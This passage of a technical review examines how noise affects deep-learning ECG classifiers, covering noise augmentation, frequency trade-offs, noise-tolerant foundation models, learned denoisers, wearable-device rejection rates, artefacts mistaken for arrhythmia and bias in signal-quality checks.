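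Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model clears, fell under noise even for the noise-adapted model. Khunte and colleagues set each model's decision threshold on clean validation recordings so that it found 90% of the patients with a weak ventricle. Out of 1,000 healthy people, the noise-adapted model wrongly flagged 324 on clean recordings, 477 under portable-device noise and 605 under electrode motion. The standard model wrongly flagged 921 under electrode motion. Only 8.8% of all the people it flagged there had the condition, compared with about 8% of the whole test set, so its positive results were almost useless.

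Much of this loss seems to come from a shift in the scores rather than from lost information. Under electrode motion, the noise-adapted model's sensitivity rose from 0.92 to 0.97 while its specificity fell, which means that noise raised the scores of healthy and ill people alike. Its AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank people, fell by just 0.04. A higher threshold for noisy recordings might restore some of the specificity, but choosing it would require noisy data, and applying it would require knowing which recordings are noisy.

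The benefit carried over to noise recordings that were not in the training data, probably partly because the four bands together cover most of the frequencies at which recorded noise overlaps the heartbeat. Venton and colleagues also found that noise in the training data generally made a network more robust to unseen noise. However, Venton and Aston found that training on recorded noise gave little protection against noise extracted from hospital ECGs by filtering, and vice versa.

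Khunte and colleagues chose their frequency bands to imitate the artefacts in the test, so the model had been trained on similar types of noise, though not on the noise recordings used in the test. They caution that noise specific to a device might still cause problems.

### A frequency trade-off in image classifiers

Noise augmentation can also do harm. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, asked why training on Gaussian noise or on adversarial examples helps against some image defects and hurts against others. They started from Ford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. They looked for an explanation in the frequencies of the images. In photographs, high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as grain and sharp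 edges, and low frequencies are slow changes across the picture, such as a gradient in the sky.

They attribute this to the spectrum of photographs. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so white noise obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noisy photographs learns to rely on coarse patterns rather than fine detail. This makes it more robust to grain but less robust to anything that disturbs coarse patterns, such as fog or faded contrast.

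They tested this by adding one sine pattern at a time to small photographs, always at the same strength. The ordinary network was sensitive to nearly every frequency except the lowest. Both kinds of augmented training made the network far less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the lowest ones. On noise confined to a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the two trained with augmentation.

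These are percentage accuracies on the same photographs, averaged over five severity levels. AutoAugment is a training recipe that applies a mixture of image transformations, here without changes in brightness or contrast.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial examples | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise (fine grain) | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
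| Impulse noise (random bad pixels) | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Reduced contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 defects | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Under reduced contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 5 points on average across all severities, so the 30-point drop that Ford and colleagues reported applies to the extreme case. Training on Gaussian noise lowered it by 25 points on average.

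Yin and colleagues trained an image classifier on low-frequency noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The classifier became more tolerant of single low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy under the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Unlike random noise with a matching spectrum, fog reduces contrast in a way that depends on the picture. Synthetic noise matched to the spectrum of an ECG artefact could similarly mislead a developer about a classifier's robustness to the real artefact.

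Varied training with AutoAugment did better, beating the ordinary network on 14 of the 15 defects. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) instead averages the predictions of two specialized networks. One was trained on Gaussian noise and blur, with a penalty that smooths the output of its first layer, and the other on contrast changes. The smoothing penalty alone cut the mean error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but it raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8% and worsened performance on low-frequency defects. The two networks together improved on both clean and corrupted images.

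### What the trade-off would predict for ECGs

At 500 samples a second, most of the power of white noise lies above the main frequencies of the heartbeat. A network trained on white noise, or adversarially, should therefore learn to rely on the slower parts of the trace. It should tolerate EMG interference better, except for tremor at 3–12 Hz, but baseline wander worse. These predictions are extrapolated from images and are not findings about ECGs.

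The second half of the prediction is less certain. A photograph holds a lot of information in its lowest frequencies, but an ECG has almost none below the heart rate, so a network can ignore slow drift without losing any of the heartbeat. Harm may be more likely under electrode motion, because its band of 1 to 10 Hz coincides with the P and T waves, and a network trained on white noise would rely more heavily on those waves.

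Results from ECG experiments are mixed. The noise-adapted model of Khunte and colleagues never trained on noise below 3 Hz, yet it outperformed the standard model under recorded baseline wander (0.88 to 0.80). This counts against the simple version of the prediction, though their noise was far from white. One in four training noise draws had all its power between 3 and 12 Hz, a band that contains less than 4% of white noise's power at this sampling rate. Their training therefore pushed the network toward low frequencies less than the image networks' training did.

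Ma and Liang's results only partly match the findings on images. On twelve-lead recordings, their two most strongly adversarially trained networks did worse than the standard network under uniform noise, although the image results suggest they should have done better. The same two networks lost more accuracy to the smooth attack than to PGD, which is consistent with the image results. Yin and colleagues found that the worst-case changes for an adversarially trained image network were concentrated at low frequencies, and the smooth attack suppresses fast changes.

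Preprocessing can completely hide a low-frequency weakness, as the median filter may have done when Li, Fang and colleagues tested DeepArrhythmia under drift. None of these studies tested the prediction directly. A direct test would involve training three versions of the same ECG network, one on clean signals, one on signals with added white noise and one on PGD examples, and comparing them under recorded muscle noise, electrode motion and drift, with and without a high-pass filter.

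### Pretraining for noise and missing leads

A foundation model is a large network that learns general features from many recordings before developers adapt it to particular tasks. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) built noise tolerance into this first stage, using about 800,000 ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients. Their network summarises each recording as a list of numbers, and a small added layer turns these numbers into diagnoses.

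Part of the training teaches the network to produce similar representations for an ECG and its text report. A retrieval program first adds the typical waveform features of the patient's diagnoses to the report, taking them from a medical education website.

The tolerance comes from a second part, in which a student network learns from two teachers:

1. The program makes eight badly damaged and two lightly damaged versions of a recording.
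2. The teacher summarises only the light versions, and the student summarises all ten.
3. The student's weights change so that its summaries of the damaged versions match the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's.

Training alternates between two kinds of damage, each with its own teacher. On even steps, leads are missing, with one to six left in the bad versions. On odd steps, the damage is noise from the three MIT-BIH records at −10 to 0 dB, and the two light versions are the original recording and a filtered copy.

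The table gives the AUROC for all 71 labels of PTB-XL. ECG-FM is a foundation model pretrained on over 2.5 million ECGs. BYOL and SimCLR are general pretraining methods that Nguyen and colleagues applied to the same data as their own method.

| Test recordings | TolerantECG | ECG-FM | BYOL | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.915 | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Noisy | 0.912 | 0.869 | 0.883 | 0.871 |
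| Leads missing | 0.903 | 0.870 | 0.877 | 0.860 |
| Noisy, with leads missing | 0.893 | 0.861 | 0.866 | 0.847 |

TolerantECG scored highest in every row, but it already had much of its advantage on the original recordings. Its score fell by 0.003 with noise, against 0.005 for both ECG-FM and SimCLR. With both noise and missing leads, its score fell by 0.022 and ECG-FM's by only 0.013. Before testing, the team adapted every model on a mixture of original, noisy and incomplete recordings. This noise augmentation probably explains why scores fell so little even for the models without special pretraining for noise.

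The noise test was also gentler than −10 dB suggests. The program added noise to each lead with a probability of one half, so about six of the twelve leads stayed clean in a typical recording. Pretraining, adaptation and testing also used the same three half-hour noise records. Nguyen and colleagues do not describe splitting these records into separate stretches, so the network had probably been trained on much of the test noise, as in the experiments of Venton and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the three noise types limit the training, and say that developers can add others.

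### Denoising before classification

A learned denoiser takes a noisy trace and returns an estimate of the clean one. Researchers train it on pairs made by adding noise to recordings that are already fairly clean. In *DR-net-Mamba*, Morel, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2026) built one that processes a single lead at 360 samples a second. A convolutional network first shortens the signal by a factor of 20. Three Mamba blocks then carry a running summary along the whole recording, so distant heartbeats can help restore a damaged one. The network then expands the signal to its original length, and a second network compares the result with the noisy input and restores fine detail.

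Training used a mix of drift, muscle noise, electrode motion and white noise, with separate stretches of the MIT-BIH noise records kept for testing. On PTB-XL recordings with an SNR of about 1 dB, the cleaned traces were at least 0.83 dB closer to the originals than those of seven earlier denoisers.

They then measured whether the cleaning helps a diagnosis. The test used stronger noise, with an SNR of about −1.5 dB, and compared a denoiser with the simpler remedy of training the classifier on noise:

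| Classifier trained on | Test recordings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | Clean | 0.925 |
| Clean signals | Noisy | 0.879 |
| Clean signals | Noisy, then denoised | 0.909 |
| Noisy signals | Noisy | 0.923 |

Denoising recovered about two thirds of the performance lost to noise, and training on noise recovered nearly all of it. Morel and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the noise-trained classifier because it was trained and tested on the same types and levels of noise. It would also need retraining for each new task, whereas one denoiser can serve many classifiers. Both points are fair, but the denoiser was also trained on the noise family used in the test. For a developer who controls the classifier, these figures support trying noise augmentation first.

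Noise shifted the scores here as it did for the weak-ventricle models. One classifier's sensitivity rose from 0.815 on clean recordings to 0.852 on noisy ones, while its specificity fell from 0.863 to 0.697. The best denoisers raised specificity back to about 0.84.

### How a denoiser can remove or invent features

Many denoisers, including DR-net-Mamba, train by minimising the squared difference between their output and the clean trace. When noise hides a feature completely, the output with the smallest expected error is the average of all the clean traces that could lie underneath. If nine in ten of those traces have a P wave of 0.2 mV and the tenth has none because of atrial fibrillation, the best output has a P wave of 0.18 mV in every case. The denoiser would then add a false sign of normal rhythm to the trace of the patient with atrial fibrillation. If the proportions were reversed,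 it would shrink a real P wave to 0.02 mV.

The results of Morel and colleagues show signs of such losses. Doctors recognise hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, largely by tall QRS complexes. One classifier found 63% of hypertrophy cases on clean recordings and 64% on recordings with strong noise, but only 30% to 56% after denoising, depending on the denoiser. Part of this drop amounts to a stricter threshold, because false alarms fell too. However, three of the ten denoisers also lowered the AUROC for hypertrophy from its value of 0.872 on the noisy recordings, one of them by only 0.002. The other two lowered it to 0.854 and 0.864, and may have removed diagnostic information. Morel and colleagues report that their denoiser can over-smooth sharp features. After the twentyfold shortening, one step covers 56 ms, about as long as the QRS details that reveal a conduction fault.

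Denoising also helps less when the noise is mild. At an SNR of about 1 dB, the AUROC for detecting changes in the ST segment and T wave was 0.896 on the noisy recordings. Nine of the ten denoisers lowered it, and the tenth, a version of the Mamba network trained separately for each lead, raised it to 0.899. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but they give no reason to denoise such recordings before looking for ST changes. Under the stronger noise, the Mamba denoisers raised the AUROC from 0.863 to between 0.880 and 0.887.

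Older denoising methods can also add false features to a trace. Wavelet denoising breaks the trace into short wave-like pieces and discards the small ones. According to *Enhancing Imbalanced Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026), when the noise is strong, one form of it can produce ripples at the Q and S waves, the small dips on either side of the R peak. A false Q wave matters because a deep Q wave can be a sign of an old heart attack.

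*CLEAR* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small denoising network, with 28,330 weights, that uses no future samples and so could run on a live signal. It takes ten seconds of one lead and estimates the noise, which the program subtracts. It also marks where the artefact lies and grades the recording as good, noisy or unusable. On PTB-XL recordings with added noise, it cut the error by 64% and raised the F1 score for finding R peaks from 0.941 to 0.964. The paper also reports the denoiser's failures in unusual detail.

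On recordings with weak mains hum, however, the network more than doubled the error, from 0.041 to 0.094 in scaled units. It reduced the hum but added more error by distorting the rest of the trace than it removed. The network recognised hum well, with an F1 score of 0.94, so detecting an artefact did not ensure a safe correction. On the 69% of these recordings in which a simple detector detected the hum, a plain notch filter left an error of 0.040, compared with 0.092 for the network.

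Clean recordings could also be distorted. The quality check passed 99.98% of them, but the largest change to a single sample was about 4.1 on a scale that Li, Lu and colleagues cut off at ±5. A recording with a small average error can therefore still contain a large local one, and a brief change in the wrong place is enough to alter a diagnosis.

Both teams also filtered their "clean" recordings to 1–45 Hz before training. This removed much of the 0.05–150 Hz band that diagnostic standards call for, along with the fine notches in the QRS complex. The denoisers learned to reproduce this narrower signal and were scored against it. The recordings also contained some noise, which the networks learned to reproduce as if it came from the heart.

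### Estimating whether a cleaned trace is reliable

Kamel and Nadeem (2026), in *TrustFlow-ECG*, address this danger by also estimating the error in the cleaned trace. Their first network takes ten seconds of a single lead, at 125 samples a second, and predicts in one step the correction that would turn it into a clean trace. A second, smaller network takes the noisy trace, the cleaned trace and the difference between them, and estimates the error. During training, they calculated the target for this estimate from the clean recording, combining the error in the waveform with errors in the R peaks and the heart rate.

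They tested it on 4,000 windows from eight MIT-BIH recordings kept out of training, with five kinds of artefact at 0 to 20 dB. The estimated risk ranked the windows much as the true risk did, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Rejecting the riskiest fifth improved what remained:

| Windows kept | Waveform error | F1 score for R peaks | Error in heart rate (beats a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.185 | 0.878 | 6.3 |
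| Safest 80% | 0.135 | 0.918 | 4.9 |
| Safest 70% | 0.117 | 0.929 | 4.4 |

On 9,675 windows from PTB-XL, without retraining, the rank correlation fell to 0.75, and rejecting a fifth of the windows reduced the heart-rate error only from 10.5 to 9.3 beats a minute. The method therefore still works on another hospital's recordings, but it helps less.

The risk score poorly detects an invented P wave because it combines waveform error, R peaks and heart rate, and a small false wave changes the waveform error only slightly and the other two not at all. Kamel and Nadeem did not test whether a diagnosis made from the windows they kept would be correct.

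When the second network received only the cleaned trace, the rank correlation between estimated and true risk fell to 0.32, compared with 0.75 when it received only the noisy trace. A cleaned trace can look convincing and still be wrong, and most of the evidence of the error is in the original recording. A hospital that keeps only the cleaned trace would lose that evidence.

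## Noisy recordings from clinics and wearable devices

Laboratory tests add noise to a fairly clean recording. Hospitals and wearable devices also produce recordings that were noisy from the start, some with lost electrode contact, clipped peaks, or muscle noise from a patient whose heart is racing from exertion. Testing a classifier on these recordings does not require assuming that noise simply adds to the heart's signal. But no clean copy of the same heartbeats exists, so researchers have to compare recordings from different people.

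### Atrial fibrillation in hospital recordings with noise notes

Technical experts noted four kinds of problem in the PTB-XL recordings: baseline drift, static noise, burst noise and electrode problems. In *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-Based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation*, Bender, Gemke and colleagues (2023) used these notes to sort 3,514 ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs, made up of all 1,514 recordings with atrial fibrillation and the first 2,000 normal ones. They then ran a network that another group had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs, and kept that group's decision threshold.

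| | No noise note | At least one noise note |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 2,678 | 836 |
| Recordings with atrial fibrillation | 1,097 | 417 |
| Atrial fibrillation missed | 106 (9.7%) | 59 (14.1%) |
| Normal rhythm called atrial fibrillation | 1 of 1,581 | 2 of 419 |

Bender and colleagues report missed cases as 3.96% and 7.06%. These percentages work out to whole numbers of recordings only if they are shares of all recordings in each group, so the table shows them instead as shares of the patients with atrial fibrillation. The gap between the recalculated rates, 9.7% and 14.1%, would arise by chance about once in 80 comparisons. False alarms were rare in both groups.

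They also compared each kind of noise with equally many recordings that had no note, drawn at random 100 times:

| Note | Recordings | Accuracy | Accuracy without a note (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline drift | 305 | 97.7% | 96.8% ± 0.9 |
| Static noise | 478 | 94.6% | 96.8% ± 0.7 |
| Burst noise | 156 | 94.9% | 96.9% ± 1.3 |
| Electrode problems | 6 | 100% | 96.3% ± 8.0 |

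Drift made little difference, and if anything the network did slightly better with it. One likely reason is that slow drift leaves the irregular gaps between R peaks intact. Another is that the two million routine recordings used to train the network probably include many with drift, whereas the networks that did badly under Jia and colleagues' artificial drift had trained on data without any. Bender and colleagues suggest that the network may partly mistake drift or static noise for P waves. That would make it miss atrial fibrillation, which fits the static noise result but not the drift result.

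The two tables do not quite match. The accuracies by type imply about 41 errors in total, but the overall rates imply 61, even though every recording in the noisy group has at least one of the four notes. Accuracy without a note is also higher in the second table (about 96.8%) than is consistent with the overall rates (96.0%). The cause of the mismatch may have raised both columns by similar amounts, in which case the comparison for drift still holds.

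Bender and colleagues also tried to measure noise directly, as the ratio of power between 0.66 and 2.5 Hz to power at all other frequencies. This ratio ranged from −33 to −8 dB and did not separate recordings with notes from those without. The QRS complex has most of its power at 10–20 Hz, so the formula counts much of the heartbeat as noise.

### What confounds the comparison

Of the recordings with atrial fibrillation, 27.5% had a noise note, compared with 21.0% of the normal ones. Sicker patients may be more restless or find it harder to lie flat. The arrhythmia also produces a fine ripple between beats, which a technician could mistake for noise. In either case, the noisy group may contain harder cases as well as noisier traces, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

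Missing notes could instead make noise seem less harmful than it is. Only 22% of PTB-XL recordings have any notes, and some of the others, which are treated as clean, may also be noisy.

Noise also affects the reference diagnosis, because the doctor who makes it reads the same noisy trace. This problem does not arise when noise is added to a clean recording, because the label comes from the original. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024) measured how recording quality affected agreement between doctors in SAFER, a British screening programme in which older people record 30-second ECGs at home by holding a small device between their thumbs. Two experienced cardiologists independently read 1,843 of these recordings. They agreed on 88% of the recordings of adequate quality and 63% of the 139 of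 low quality. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises outright contradictions most and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for the adequate recordings and 0.17 for the low-quality ones.

Software and a nurse had already flagged most of these recordings as suspicious, so agreement on ordinary traces would be higher. Still, a classifier that matched one cardiologist perfectly would seem to make many errors on the poor recordings when tested against the other. Repeated recording improves agreement. The cardiologists agreed on 80% of the participants who had at least 67 adequate recordings, but on only 53% of those with fewer.

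### How often a wearable recording gives no answer

In the main SAFER trial and a smaller pilot, 13,741 people aged 70 and over made 1,127,264 recordings, and the programme's software graded 3.7% of them as too poor to interpret. Prathivadi Bhayankaram, Mant and colleagues (2024), in *Telephone training to improve ECG quality in remote screening for atrial fibrillation*, found that just over half of the participants made no poor recordings, while for 464 people at least a quarter were poor. Practice seemed to help more than advice, since among people who had trouble early on, the typical share of poor recordings fell from 42% to 18% if a researcher phoned to coach them, and from 33% to 14% if nobody did.

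Smartwatches leave more recordings unclassified, partly because their software also rejects recordings for reasons other than noise. Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*, tested 74 patients before and after cardioversion, an electric shock that restores normal rhythm. The watch does not classify the rhythm if the heart rate is below 50 or above 150 beats a minute. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* compares four consumer devices on the same 206 patients. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* evaluates a watch whose software has a separate "Noise" category. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* and *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation* followed people after ablation, a procedure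 that destroys the heart tissue responsible for an arrhythmia.

| Source | Device and setting | Recordings | Without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prathivadi Bhayankaram and colleagues | Handheld recorder at home | 1,127,264 | 3.7% |
| *Continuous smartwatch monitoring* | Smartwatch, 12 months after ablation | 3,604 | 5.1% |
| *Analog Smartwatch* | Smartwatch, "Noise" category only | 262 | 6.9% |
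| *Reducing the burden* | Four consumer devices | 824 | 16% |
| Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues | Apple Watch, around cardioversion | 129 | 27.9% |
| *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up* | Apple Watch, after ablation | 1,093 | 31.3% |

These rates are not directly comparable. In the last study, participants chose which recordings to send and sent inconclusive ones more often than ones the watch had labeled normal, so 31.3% is probably higher than the rate in everyday use. The 16% may be too low, because the researchers excluded 52 of their original 258 patients for missing recordings.

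When doctors looked into why recordings had failed, however, noise was the main reason. Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues examined the 32 recordings that the watch had marked as poor or inconclusive and attributed 21 to noise or a wandering baseline. Most of the others had premature beats or a weak signal. The patients had rested their arms on a table or on their legs while a researcher watched, so conditions at home are likely to be worse.

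### Accuracy with and without the rejected recordings

A device that leaves some recordings unclassified can look very accurate on the rest. Among the recordings it classified, the Apple Watch found 43 of 46 cases of atrial fibrillation, a sensitivity of 93.5%, and correctly identified all 47 recordings with normal rhythm. If unclassified recordings count as errors, its sensitivity falls to 66.2% and its specificity from 100% to 73.4%. The analogue smartwatch's sensitivity similarly fell from 96.3% to 77% when the analysis included the categories "Noise" and "other arrhythmia".

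The fairer figure depends on what happens after the device fails to classify a recording. An unclassified recording does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, and the wearer can try again. In the Apple Watch study, a second attempt cut the number of poor or inconclusive results from 32 to 15, with no false alarms. A third attempt cut it to 11, but specificity dropped to 96.5%, so Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues advise repeating the recording only once.

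Doctors could name a rhythm for 34 of the 36 recordings that the watch had left unclassified. With their readings included, sensitivity was 89.2% and specificity 93.8%, both lower than on the recordings that the watch had classified. The rejected recordings were therefore harder for the doctors too. Trained readers still did better than the watches' software across the 18 studies pooled in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025), with a sensitivity of 96% against 86% and a specificity of 95% against 94%. The readers found about 3% of the recordings difficult to interpret.

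According to Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues, the manufacturer's own test of the Apple Watch reported a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.3% after excluding the 8% of recordings that the watch could not classify. Comparing these figures with those of an independent study requires first checking how each study handled unclassified recordings.

### Hospital models on handheld and patch recorders

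A developer may have only hospital ECGs to train a model meant for a portable device. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested eight foundation models for this use, including their own, RELAY. They adapted each model to the twelve-lead recordings of PTB-XL, then applied it without further training to two collections from portable devices. One is the 2017 PhysioNet collection, recorded with a handheld device, which Han and colleagues also used. The other holds 58,657 ten-second windows from adhesive patches worn by 11,000 patients.

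Most of these models require twelve leads, so the researchers filled the eleven missing ones with zeros. A detached electrode can produce the same flat line, so an absent lead and a failed one can give the model identical input. RELAY avoids the problem by cutting each available lead into short segments and linking them in a network, so a single lead makes a smaller network. Its pretraining on 9.2 million ECGs also used random selections of one to twelve leads.

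| Model | Mean AUROC, twelve leads, 24 hospital tests | AUROC, handheld device | AUROC, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELAY | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| ECG-CPC | 0.897 | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ECGFM-KED | 0.860 | 0.413 | 0.493 |

The hospital column covers many more diagnoses than the device columns, so only the rankings are comparable across columns. ECG-CPC had the highest average on hospital recordings but was not much better than guessing on device recordings.

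Decision thresholds carried over even less well to the device recordings. Coppola and colleagues set each threshold so that the model correctly ruled out atrial fibrillation in 90% of the people without it in the hospital data. On the device recordings, four of the seven older models flagged almost everyone as having atrial fibrillation, and three found at most 11% of the cases on the handheld device. RELAY did best. It found 98.7% of the cases on that device, but ruled out atrial fibrillation in only 41.4% of the other recordings. Khunte and colleagues saw the same kind of shift when they added noise to single-lead ECGs.

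Noise is only one possible cause of the loss. The device recordings also differ from hospital ones in the number of leads, electrode position and hardware. When Coppola and colleagues kept only lead I of the hospital recordings and added no noise, the average AUROC fell by 12 points for RELAY and by 15 to 35 points for the other models, so missing leads alone could account for much of the loss. Their experiment on device recordings measures how well a model performs on a new device overall, which is what a clinic needs to know, but not how much a better electrode would help.

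### Artefacts mistaken for arrhythmia

Brief noise in handheld recordings easily causes false alarms for atrial fibrillation. It creates spikes that software counts as heartbeats, which makes a regular rhythm look irregular, and an irregular rhythm is the main sign of the condition. *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections* names such noise as the main source of falsely detected beats in screening.

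The problem is worse because the disease is rare. If 10 of 1,000 people are in atrial fibrillation when they make a recording, software with the pooled accuracy from the 18 smartwatch studies would flag about 9 of them and 59 of the others, so only 13% of its alarms would be right. In *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Dave, Dave and Moussa (2026) report that the share of correct automated alerts, before clinicians checked them, was as low as 5% in REHEARSE-AF, a screening trial with a handheld device.

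Hospital-type machines make fewer such errors, but doctors do not always catch them. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, rechecked 988 ECGs from Swedish primary care in which the software had reported one of these two arrhythmias. The software was wrong in 89 cases, including 34% of its reports of flutter. In one of these cases, movements of the left leg had produced waves that looked like flutter. The error was recognizable because lead I, which does not use the left leg, was clean.

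Premature beats caused about half of the 89 errors, and major artefacts were present in nine, roughly 1% of all the reports. The doctors' readings were available for 77 of the 89 cases, and in 36 of those the doctor had accepted the mistake. Twelve patients started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, and none had a major bleed on record. Lindow and colleagues do not say how many of the twelve were treated because of an error caused by artefact.

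Clinicians also misread noisy traces themselves, and individual cases show how far the consequences can go:

- Aboulmaaty (2026), in *When the ECG Misleads*, describes a patient who underwent ablation for atrial fibrillation. The original recording from a portable monitor turned out to show signal interference.
- *Clinical Consequences of ECG Artifact Mimicking Ventricular Tachycardia* summarises a 1999 report by Knight and colleagues on 12 patients. All had undergone an inappropriate procedure because doctors took artefact for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles.
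- DeLeon, Weeks and colleagues (2023), in *Two Cases of Intraoperative ECG Artifact Mimicking Ventricular Tachycardia*, report an operation in which the team saw an apparent ventricular tachycardia, suspected poisoning by the local anaesthetic and gave the patient an infusion of fat emulsion to treat it.
- Ul Haiy, Abdul Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Tremor Artifact Presenting as Pseudo-Ventricular Tachycardia*, describe a woman with a tremor whose monitor showed up to 240 beats a minute. An emergency team came and gave her intravenous magnesium. Her pulse was 93. (Her magnesium was in fact low, so the treatment was not entirely needless.)

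Comparing leads often exposes such artefacts, but not always. The tremor in the last case appeared in every lead, and the clue was a row of normal QRS complexes still visible inside the large waves. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* covers 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping. In eight of them, only one of the seven leads was free of artefact, and the bedside screen often did not display that lead. A classifier that takes a single lead as input cannot compare leads at all.

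Case reports prove that these errors happen but give no rate, since nobody counts the artefacts that clinicians recognise in time.

### Declining to classify

Software can avoid some of these errors by declining to name a rhythm. One way is to add a "too noisy" class, as in the 2017 PhysioNet competition and the analogue smartwatch. People label some training recordings as noisy, and the classifier learns to predict that label just as it learns to predict the diagnoses. Another way is to use a separate signal-quality model to reject poor recordings before they reach the classifier.

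Either method works well only if it rejects recordings because of noise and not because of disease. The analogue smartwatch labelled 13 of 100 patients with atrial fibrillation as "Noise", compared with at most one of 113 with normal rhythm. Refusals were also more common in people over 65, the usual target of screening. The Apple Watch's heart rate limit had a similar effect. Of 119 recordings after ablation that the watch declined because of a high heart rate, 68 showed atrial fibrillation.

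Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, show how serious this drawback can be for rarer conditions. In a 2022 project, they trained a network to separate clean from noisy ten-second recordings, using 40,000 examples from a chest-worn recorder. It did well on tests of noise detection, catching 215 of 221 noisy recordings in a test set labelled by cardiologists and passing 91% of the clean ones. It also rejected nearly all of the pure noise in the MIT-BIH noise records.

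They then ran it on 34,905 hospital ECGs from the Chinese city of Ningbo, which they presumed to be clean:

| Diagnosis | Recordings | Called clean |
|---|---|---|
| Slow normal rhythm (sinus bradycardia) | 11,919 | 92.8% |
| Normal rhythm | 6,058 | 90.6% |
| Atrial flutter | 5,164 | 67.7% |
| ST depression | 275 | 65.5% |
| Complete right bundle branch block | 225 | 59.1% |
| Paced beats | 265 | 57.7% |
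| 59 rarer abnormalities together | 1,445 | 51.2% |

The network rejected about 49% of recordings with the rarer abnormalities and 9% of normal recordings. Nobody checked these recordings for noise, and some of the sicker patients may really have trembled, but that could hardly explain the difference. Rejection followed the shape of the heartbeat, so recordings with normal-looking beats at an unusual rate mostly passed, while those with unusually shaped beats often failed.

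The training data probably explain this. The recordings came from only 24 people, 21 of them with atrial fibrillation, so they included few other diseases. Mao and colleagues also produced the training labels automatically, with rules that included template matching, which compares each beat with a typical one. Recordings whose beats vary in shape tend to fail this comparison even if they contain no noise, and the network would have learned to make the same mistake.

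A newer algorithm in *Reducing the burden* gave no answer for only 1.2% of the 824 device recordings, compared with 16% for the manufacturers' software. Fewer refusals help patients only if the additional answers are right, so a report of a low refusal rate should include the accuracy on the newly answered recordings.

The overall pass rate can hide the damage from a biased quality check. If 10% of a clinic's patients had one of the rarer abnormalities and everyone else had a normal rhythm, the network of Mao and colleagues would pass 87% of the recordings. More than a third of the rejected recordings would come from patients with an abnormality. Such patients would account for only 6% of the recordings that passed, so any accuracy figure based on those recordings would describe a healthier group than the clinic treats.
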